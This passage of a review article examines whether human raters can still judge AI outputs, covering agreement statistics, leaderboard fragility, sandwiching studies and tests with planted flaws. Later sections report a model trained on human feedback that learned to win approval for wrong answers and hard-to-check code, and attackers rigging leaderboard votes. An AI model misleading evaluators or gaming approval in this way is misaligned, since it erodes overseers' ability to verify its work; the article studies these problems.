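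In this example, the experts can easily tell the models' work from a professional's. They would pass that source test, but passing would be little evidence of whether they could tell the two models apart. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, calls a benchmark saturated when its tasks have become so easy that all the top models perform similarly. A saturated benchmark needs a harder comparison, and the raters may still have plenty to contribute.

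Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. Reporting has moved in that direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of GPT-5.5's successor, uses GDPval-AA v2, a version that reports Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of 1,748 against GPT-5.5's 1,494 corresponds to winning about 81% of the time on the usual Elo scale. On the original measure, a later model could have gained at most 15 points over GPT-5.5.

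OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next major model, includes no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that adapted the benchmark, found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which corresponds to beating Sol about 44% of the time. The older model can evidently do better on a particular set of tasks, so a team scoring its raters can't assume that the newer model is the right answer. However, the Elo ratings don't come from the original expert comparisons and can't show whether human experts would notice the same differences.

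### Two votes that changed a leaderboard

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how many votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change which model came first. Trying every combination is impossible because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking in full. The full recalculation ensures that any change it finds is real, though the method can miss some.

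On Chatbot Arena, removing two of more than 57,000 votes was enough to change which model ranked first. MT-Bench was much more robust, but removing 83 of its 2,575 evaluations (about 3%) also changed the top-ranked model.

A few votes can matter this much partly because leaderboards use essentially the same scoring formula as reward models, in which an unexpected result moves the scores more than an expected one. If a leading model loses to a weak one, that single vote can lower its score more than several routine wins raise it. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the research, senior author Tamara Broderick says that some of the influential votes looked like mistakes, because the user rejected an answer that seemed clearly better. She suggests that users may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

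This result is weaker evidence against human raters than it may appear. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter. If two votes can reverse the order of the top two models, those models must have been almost tied. Readers could see this from the scores and their confidence intervals, but not from the ranks alone. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile as those based on human votes.

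Raters who can identify the source of an answer pose a separate risk to leaderboards. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers worked out which model had written an answer and then consistently voted for or against that model. These attackers would do very well on a source-discrimination test, but their votes would carry no oversight signal.

### What makes two models easier to tell apart

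Raters can best tell a weak model from a strong one when the gap in capability is large. GDPval's experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, o3's in 35.2% and GPT-5's in 39.0%. The test separated GPT-4o from GPT-5 easily, but o3 and GPT-5 were less than 4 points apart. Experts also agreed with one another most often about the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak models' work being easier to distinguish from a professional's, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who ignored the files and each favoured the human seven times out of eight would agree 78% of the time.

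Harder tasks can make weak and strong models easier or harder to tell apart, because a task may be hard for the models or hard for the raters. On GDPval, models' win rates were highest on tasks that took a professional less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so long tasks gave experts more faults to find. But Findeis describes poor annotation quality as a problem for vote-based benchmarks when answers involve long factual, mathematical or coding work. A good test item is one that a weak model is likely to get wrong in a way the rater can check.

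Two teams using the same models and raters could reach opposite conclusions about whether the raters were saturated just by choosing different questions. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, the gap between the two groups of models ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points depending on the question. It averaged 48 points on reasoning and 19 on professional knowledge.

Lee works out when choosing prompts more cleverly helps. He proves that if a difference between models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgements does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, a team can collect a few judgements on every kind of prompt and then collect the rest where the models differ most. In most of the data he examined, the difference was spread thinly, so a team usually can't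 avoid collecting more judgements.

These studies provide only weak evidence about expertise, because none of them gave the same outputs to experts and non-experts. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, but it differed from Chatbot Arena in both respects, and the gaps between its leading models may simply have been larger. GDPval's experts had relevant training, but they also had an hour and all the reference files. The translation research described earlier comes closer to isolating expertise, because professionals and non-experts ranked the same translations. A team can test whether its raters fail for lack of expertise by giving the same pairs to specialists, with the same files and time limit.

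## Does agreement between raters show that their judgements carry information?

Developers often have no gold labels, because nobody can say for certain which of two poems or two pieces of advice is better. They can instead give the same outputs to several raters and count how often the raters agree. Raters who guess agree only by chance, so agreement above chance means something about the outputs is guiding their choices, though it may not be quality.

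### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It can be misleading, because two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_c for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Then

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

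Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, work through an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding:

| | Vet 2: yes | Vet 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vet 1: yes** | 52 | 6 | 58 |
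| **Vet 1: no** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The vets agreed on 53 of the 60 eyes, or 88%. But Vet 1 said yes 97% of the time and Vet 2 88% of the time, so by luck alone they would both say yes to about 85.4% of eyes and both say no to about 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 85.8%, and

κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.18

Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 yeses and 26 noes. Raw agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that remember users' preferences, contains an extreme case. Two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.

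A low kappa in data like these doesn't mean the raters were guessing. If nearly every dog is healthy, two excellent vets will nearly always say yes, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa doesn't account for their agreeing because they are right. But the sample contains too few unhealthy eyes to show whether the vets can recognise one. Between them, the vets rejected eight eyes, but they both rejected only one of those.

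Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles more than two raters, missing ratings and rating scales. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

On a five-point scale, alpha can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. It still has the problem with lopsided data that *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* says affects all kappa-like measures.

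Lopsided data mostly arise with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". When raters instead choose between two outputs shown in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, and kappa is about (2 × raw agreement) − 1. Agreement of 71%, roughly the rate among GDPval's experts, then corresponds to a kappa of 0.42.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under some strong assumptions, a developer can estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement. Suppose two raters each pick the better of two outputs with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability a², or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)². So

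agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and assuming the raters do better than chance, gives

a = ½ + ½ √(2 × agreement − 1)

For 71% agreement, the square root is √0.42, or about 0.65, and accuracy comes out at about 82%.

Agreement falls towards 50% much faster than accuracy does. Raters who are right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of pairs, and raters who are right 55% of the time agree on 50.5%. By Lee's rule, a team would need about 105,000 pairs to distinguish 50.5% from chance. But labels from such raters can be used to train a reward model if the raters' mistakes are independent, so agreement near 50% is poor evidence of saturation.

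High agreement can be misleading too, because raters share mistakes. In the pool described earlier, 70% of raters choose correctly on most pairs, but only 30% do on the misleading ones. Any two raters agree 58% of the time on both kinds of pair. The formula converts 58% agreement into 70% accuracy, but the pool's true accuracy is 55%. In general, the formula gives the highest average accuracy that a pool with that level of agreement could have.

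Raters can agree perfectly however low their accuracy is. If every rater always picks the longer answer, they agree on every pair, and both kappa and alpha are 1. Their accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, which could be 50% or 20%.

Large samples don't remove a bias that most raters share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the results. The halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. The paper concludes only that the pooled preferences are reproducible, which is the right reading because a shared bias would appear in both halves.

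### Three reasons why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they are careless, because they want different things, or because the difference between the outputs is too subtle for them to see. Agreement statistics treat all of these alike. Developers can start to separate them by showing raters some items twice and including a few items with an obvious answer:

| Cause | Obvious items | Same rater, same item, later | What might help |
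|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Many mistakes | Often changes answer | Better pay, more time or other raters |
| Different tastes | Few mistakes | Usually gives the same answer | Narrower questions, or separate results for each group |
| Difference too subtle | Few mistakes | Often changes answer on close items | More information or more expert raters |

Only the last of these is saturation. Careless raters could supply oversight signal if they paid attention, and raters with different tastes already supply it, even if their votes cancel out in the total.

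*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found disagreement between raters that seems to reflect differences in personal standards. Raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement was fairly low for similarity of meaning (α = 0.329) and higher for similarity of form (α = 0.606). But when raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Although a one-point change is not trivial on a five-point scale, careless raters would sometimes have changed their scores by more.

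Stable disagreement can also come from an unclear question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of asking which answer is more "helpful". One rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Each will give the same answers next week, so repeated items won't reveal the misunderstanding, but asking raters to explain a few of their choices might.

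In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of personalised answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 74% of the others. Subtle differences should produce this pattern, though 29 comparisons are too few to distinguish 59% from chance. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had a strong preference.

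The way a question is put also affects people's judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Each person compared the answers side by side and, on another occasion, scored them one at a time. Two people comparing the same pair side by side chose the same option (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. One person's choices in the two formats matched barely more often, 60% of the time.

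Many of those mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Outright reversals were rarer, at about 12% within one person and 19% between two people. The items on which raters strongly disagreed also changed with the format, with an overlap score of only 0.25 out of 1. If some pairs were too close for anyone to judge, raters should have disagreed about them in both formats. A developer who finds heavy disagreement on an item should try another format before deciding that people can't judge it.

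### Why predictions stop at 66%

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, runs a project called Humaine in which participants talk to two unnamed AI models about a subject of their choice and then pick a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Each participant judges only their own conversations, so agreement between raters can't be calculated. The researchers instead tried to predict each person's choice from the text, using features such as length, structure, flattery and AI-judged quality.

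Their predictions were right about 66% of the time, and three attempts to do better failed:

- An AI judge that read both conversations and picked a winner improved accuracy by about one point.
- A model that sorted raters into hidden groups with different preferences made no difference.
- Features that an AI model had proposed after seeing people's choices lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when scored blind.

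Prediction was easy when one conversation was clearly better and hard when the two were close. Prolific doesn't call the other 34% noise. People might have good reasons that don't appear in the text, such as whether the advice suited their circumstances, and their votes would then contain the information that an AI judge lacks. Or they might choose differently if they voted again. Only a repeat study could distinguish these explanations, and Prolific hasn't yet run one.

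Prolific also notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' ratings, and suspects that the match with the 66% prediction accuracy is not a coincidence. This is weak support for a natural ceiling, because the two percentages are on different scales. Guessing gets 50% of predictions right, whereas the share of variation that a factor explains can be close to zero.

A rater's past votes helped predict whether they would call a tie, but hardly helped predict which model they would choose. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in raters' judgements.

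The votes also show a shared bias that agreement between raters can't reveal. After accounting for each model's overall strength, Prolific found that being more flattering by one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 12%, which would turn an even contest into a 53–47 one. Doing better at achieving the user's goal raised the odds by 28%, enough for 56–44. People rewarded flattery less than substance, but training can amplify even a small bias like this.

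That bias may matter more as models converge. The share of contests that Prolific classes as decided by surface appeal has risen from 6.6% to nearly 9%. Prolific attributes the rise to more contests being close on substance. Its measures of substance and flattery come from AI judges, so these figures are approximate. They still suggest that when raters can't see a difference in substance, some choose the answer that flatters them. Their votes may therefore not split evenly, which would look like a preference in the data.

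### Beating people at labels they disagree about

A model can also appear to have surpassed human raters because the gold labels are bad. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can sort and compare them. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6% and the best model averaged 80.1%.

People did worst on some tasks where they also disagreed with each other. When they named the emotion in a short message, they matched the gold label 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39. In one message, the writer feels like a novice when customers make dull jokes and expect a laugh. The label could reasonably be sadness, anger or surprise. When people grouped scientific papers by topic, their agreement was about zero and they scored 49.2%, while a model scored 84.6%. A paper about learning from sound and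 video together could belong with computer vision, machine learning or audio.

El Assadi and colleagues argue that models get such "superhuman" scores by reproducing the habits of whoever made the labels. If so, a developer who compared raters with these gold labels would wrongly conclude that the raters had nothing to add.

The argument doesn't explain every case. People agreed fairly well when ranking documents by relevance, but the best model still beat them on the English tasks, scoring 96.4% to their 87.2%. The evidence on agreement is thin, since only two people, both co-authors, labelled each English task, and the clustering tasks had 30 items each. Low agreement is a good reason to check the gold labels, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

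### Preferences made up on the spot

Raters may also state a preference they didn't have before they were asked. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for this using choice blindness, a technique from psychology. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. For some pairs, they then saw one answer alone, presented as their choice, and explained why they had preferred it. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected.

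Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. About 21% of participants' explanations for their choices drew on the rejected answer in this way, and 36% were too vague to link to either answer.

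The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. Participants had already chosen when the swap happened, and they could no longer see the two answers side by side. Another 34.5% of the explanations described the answer they had originally picked, so some participants kept some memory of their choice even when they didn't object to the swap. But developers who ask raters to justify their labels shouldn't treat a fluent justification as proof of a considered preference.

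Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. He randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, without copying the participants' mistakes, and trained two sizes of model on the results. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

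Under the formula that links choices to scores, an 80% preference for answer A gives a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves 68% in favour of A and reduces the gap to ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. A still scores higher, so accuracy hardly changes, and a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss that the reward for writing the better answer has nearly halved.

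Labelling mistakes weakened the signal most when the two items in a pair had close scores. Flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People in the memory study also changed their minds most often on close pairs.

The original dataset was already noisy. Its creators agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time. If the creators and raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the agreement formula gives an error rate of about 25%, and the raters' rate would be higher if the creators were more accurate. Wu infers from the same agreement rate that 10–15% of the labels are wrong, which looks too low.

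Ghafouri and colleagues looked for made-up preferences in two existing datasets. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the AI offers to help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Such extremes were not typical. When two requests meant the same thing, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

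The researchers then removed the most inconsistent raters from the harm dataset, which flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful than the inconsistent raters did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. If inconsistency were harmless noise, the two groups should have had similar averages.

However, this analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across *different* prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with the variation in a random selection of their ratings. A careful rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones would also give widely varying ratings. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five people, and a verdict from so small a panel can easily flip on a borderline prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only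 the less consistent half also changed it on 11. The study shows that harm labels depend heavily on who is on the panel, but not that the removed raters were the worse judges.

### Scoring expertise without gold labels

A good judge should give different scores to different items and similar scores to the same item each time. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeats

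*Performance-based assessment of expertise* presents it as a way to identify experts in fields without a gold standard, and applies it to auditors, among others.

Suppose three raters each give three answers a score out of 10, then score them again a week later. Discrimination is the variance of a rater's average scores for the three answers, multiplied by the number of repeats (here 2). Inconsistency is the variance between the rater's two scores for each answer, averaged over the three answers.

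| Rater | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 7 | 4, 6 | 2, 3 | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 7, 5 | 4, 6 | 3, 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 8, 7 | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 |

Ana's averages are 7.5, 5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 6.25, so her discrimination is 12.5. Ben's scores vary as much between repeats as between answers, which is what random scoring would produce on average. A real test would need many more answers, because a guesser could get a high index by luck with only three.

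Carla's case shows the index's weakness. She prefers long answers, and in this example the worst answer is the longest. She ranks the answers backwards, but so consistently that her CWS is as high as Ana's. A rater who recognises one company's model by its style and always rewards it would also score high.

The index has done reasonably well on tasks with known answers. Using only how far each ball travelled, it ranked 12 experienced golfers putting at a target in much the same order as their accuracy did (a correlation of 0.68). Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But both groups were at least pursuing the right goal, which a developer can't assume of raters.

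Repeating items adds fairly little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't simply remember their first answer. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater.

A low CWS, like a failed source test, may mean only that the answers are equally good, since even a perfect judge would then give them similar scores. If specialists rating the same answers get a much higher CWS, the answers probably differ in some way the original raters missed. The specialists' explanations can help establish whether that difference concerns quality.

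## What do experiments with non-experts, models and experts show about failing raters?

If raters can't tell two outputs apart but specialists can, the raters are missing a real difference. If specialists can't either, there may be no difference to find. Sandwiching builds this comparison into an experiment. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a detailed design and tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

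The name refers to the model's position between typical people, who are less capable than it is at some task, and experts, who are more capable. One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a lot of outdated and false material. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice out of it without consulting doctors or textbooks. They can question the model, change its instructions or retrain it, and they stop when they are convinced that its advice is good. Clinicians check the result only after that. If it falls short, the researchers can try another method of supervision.

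Because the experts stay out until the end, the non-experts have to decide for themselves when they have succeeded. Developers would be in the same position with a model that knew more than anyone available to check it.

The experts also provide an answer key for which output is better, which a source test lacks. Suppose crowd workers split evenly between a weak and a strong model's answers to tax questions. If accountants choose the strong model's answers 80% of the time, the crowd workers are missing something. If the accountants split evenly too, the answers may be equally good, or the accountants may also be unable to tell which are better. The re-evaluations of machine translation described earlier worked in much the same way, with professional translators as the experts.

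### What people and a model gained from each other

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that they knew to be unreliable.

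| | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, people were as accurate as the model when it was asked directly, but together they scored 18 points higher. A developer who saw only the first two rows might have concluded that the people were redundant.

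The experts in the last row took no part in the experiment. The researchers scored answers against existing labels, and the MMLU figure is a guess at how well a committee of specialists would do. The QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. On that task, the "non-experts" lacked time rather than knowledge, so a developer whose raters failed in the same way could give them more time.

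The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored very well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model. But this also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a more capable model would not.

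The model raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the researchers combined participants' answers, weighted by confidence, 84 of the 100 combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were correct. Some participants knew too little about the subject to check false claims that sounded plausible, so they accepted them.

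### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

Part of the 18-point gain on MMLU may not come from people supervising the model by questioning it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that a much simpler strategy could explain it, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants did describe questioning the model. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself.

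A rough calculation shows how much simple deference to the model could explain. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They will score 57%, as the participants did. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, they will score about 76% without catching any of its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues found 75.4%. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, where the real score was 76.8%, so people probably did something more useful there, such as asking for quotations and checking them against the story. The model may well be worse at questions that people can't answer, in which case deference would explain less.

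Recchia and colleagues looked for this strategy in the original chat records. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. QuALITY showed no such pattern. Deference would lead to longer chats before wrong answers, since people would ask little when they already knew the answer. But people also tend to ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, whatever their strategy, so the chat records are weak evidence by themselves.

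The distinction matters for saturation. If raters help by knowing facts the model lacks, they become redundant as the model learns those facts, but if they can spot bad reasoning about unfamiliar subjects, they may stay useful for longer.

### Worse than always agreeing

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right. Its direct answers, recorded beforehand, were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions.

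People were right about 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after chatting with the chatbot. Its direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting them.

Their judgements did add information, though. Each person had one question on which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and people got 72 of these 192 cases right (37.5%). The overall score implies that they rejected the chatbot's answer only about 18% of the time when it was correct, so they were about twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Their accuracy still fell because right answers were three times as common, so they corrected 72 wrong answers but spoiled about 103 right ones.

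Some of those 72 successes also had little to do with judgement. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation, though it had got the question wrong earlier. In 40, people found contradictions in what it told them, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or both. That is about one in five of the cases with a mistake to catch. A model with consistent but false beliefs would contradict itself less.

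Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong.

A second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question and no other AI tools. Before the research, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the answer was again correct 75% of the time. The freelancers' final accuracy averaged between 73% and 74%, whether or not they also had a list of AI-generated suggestions for what to check.

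Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a wrong answer on contract law may contain five claims, four of them true. Someone who confirms the four true claims can easily trust the conclusion, although it depends on the false one. Later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, showed the same pattern.

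Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards its own 75%, which would have helped the weakest participants and held back the best. But the group was small, and the experimenters added it after planning the main experiment and did not assign people to it at random, so the two high scorers may just have been unusually able.

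If the effect is real, a developer could make good raters redundant by showing them a strong model's answer first, because their labels would then mostly repeat that answer. Something similar could happen in a blind comparison if raters recognise the stronger model's style and expect it to be right.

### A sandwich made mostly of AI

More recent work changes what non-experts have to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps users produce a detailed specification for a website. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing site may not know how to describe its access rules or judge a long technical document, so the system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. Each answer shapes the later questions.

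The researchers treated specifications based on real websites as what the user secretly wanted, then measured the share of each specification's requirements that appeared in the finished document. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, that share rose from 35.9% after an ordinary chat to 55.4% with the tree of questions, a relative improvement of 54% that the paper presents as its headline result. But Google's coding tool reached 46.4% without asking the user anything, so the ordinary chat had apparently lowered the share. The tree of questions beat the coding tool by 9 points.

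Small, closed questions may well get useful information from people who couldn't judge the whole document, but this study offers limited evidence about people. In the main tests, an AI model with access to the target specification played the non-expert, and another played the expert. The only real non-expert worked on 10 cases, where the documents also got closer to the target as the questions went on. A simulated user who has the complete specification can't show how a real user would overlook something important.

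One result suggests what the expert layer adds. When Zhou and colleagues trained the questioning model with a reward for avoiding questions that the simulated user didn't care about, the share of requirements met rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. When they also rewarded progress towards the target specification, it reached 55.9%. Feedback from the simulated non-expert helped, but most of the improvement came from checking against the target.

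### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a model learned to win human approval without becoming more accurate, which a developer could miss without that check. The researchers had gold labels from readers with no time limit for the reading questions, and from an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the reading answers under two versions of the reward, and by 14.3 points for the programs.

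The clearest results come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, because correctness was then the same on both sides:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |

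Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540 for the original model's) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first.

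Suppose the developer had run a blind comparison between the two versions of the model and counted a vote for the trained version as correct. If raters pick the program they approve of, and guess when they approve of both or neither, the trained version's share of the votes is 50% plus half the difference in approval. A difference of 14.3 points gives it about 57%, which by Lee's rule would take around 510 judgements to detect reliably. On problems that both versions got wrong, the trained version would get 59%. The raters would pass the test, and the developer would probably conclude that they could still see improvements, even though the share of programs that evaluators judged incorrectly had risen from 31.3% to 45.7%.

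Later work casts doubt on how the trained model came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model never saw the stories. With no way to learn the right answers, the language model could only learn to argue persuasively. In their rerun of the original setup, it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

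They then repeated one of the three training setups with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise while correctness fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but some of the original result must have depended on the older model or other details.

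*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their setup as realistic. They point out that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that people with limited time can't check an answer against a long document either. This is a fair description of hurried raters, but a weaker defence of a language model that can't see the text it is asked about, and the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

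The criticism mainly affects the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the programming problems explained most of the effect there. Whatever caused the persuasive wrong answers, real people approved of them more often.

### Tests with known flaws

A known-flaw test checks directly whether raters notice an error that the experimenters know is there. The experimenters can plant the error themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of AI tools that criticise code for human raters, McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Experts can also find and mark errors that a model made by itself, as in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated worked solutions.

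Experimenters can isolate the effect of an error by planting one. They take an answer, make a single step wrong, and show some raters the original and others the altered copy. Both versions have the same author, style and length, so raters can't succeed by recognising a model. If they reject the altered version more often, they must have noticed something about the change. A source test can't isolate an error's effect, because two models' answers differ in many respects.

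Known-flaw tests also work when all the answers come from one model, as they often do in feedback training. They can also show which mistakes raters miss. A team might find that its raters catch 90% of arithmetic slips but only 20% of false citations, so their judgements are still useful for checking arithmetic but nearly useless for checking citations.

Raters need to see sound answers too, since a rater who rejects everything catches every flaw. The same d′ formula applies, with flawed answers in place of AI outputs. A rater who rejects 70% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.8. One who rejects 95% of flawed answers and 80% of sound ones catches more flaws but has a d′ of only 0.8.

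The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the ones a model makes, especially once training has removed those that raters catch. In the programming experiment, evaluators caught about 70% of the original model's faulty programs but only 52% of the trained model's faulty programs for the same problems. A team that tested its raters only on the original model's errors would have overestimated their detection rate for the trained model by 18 percentage points.

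Wen and colleagues found an even larger gap with software, using a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on faulty programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

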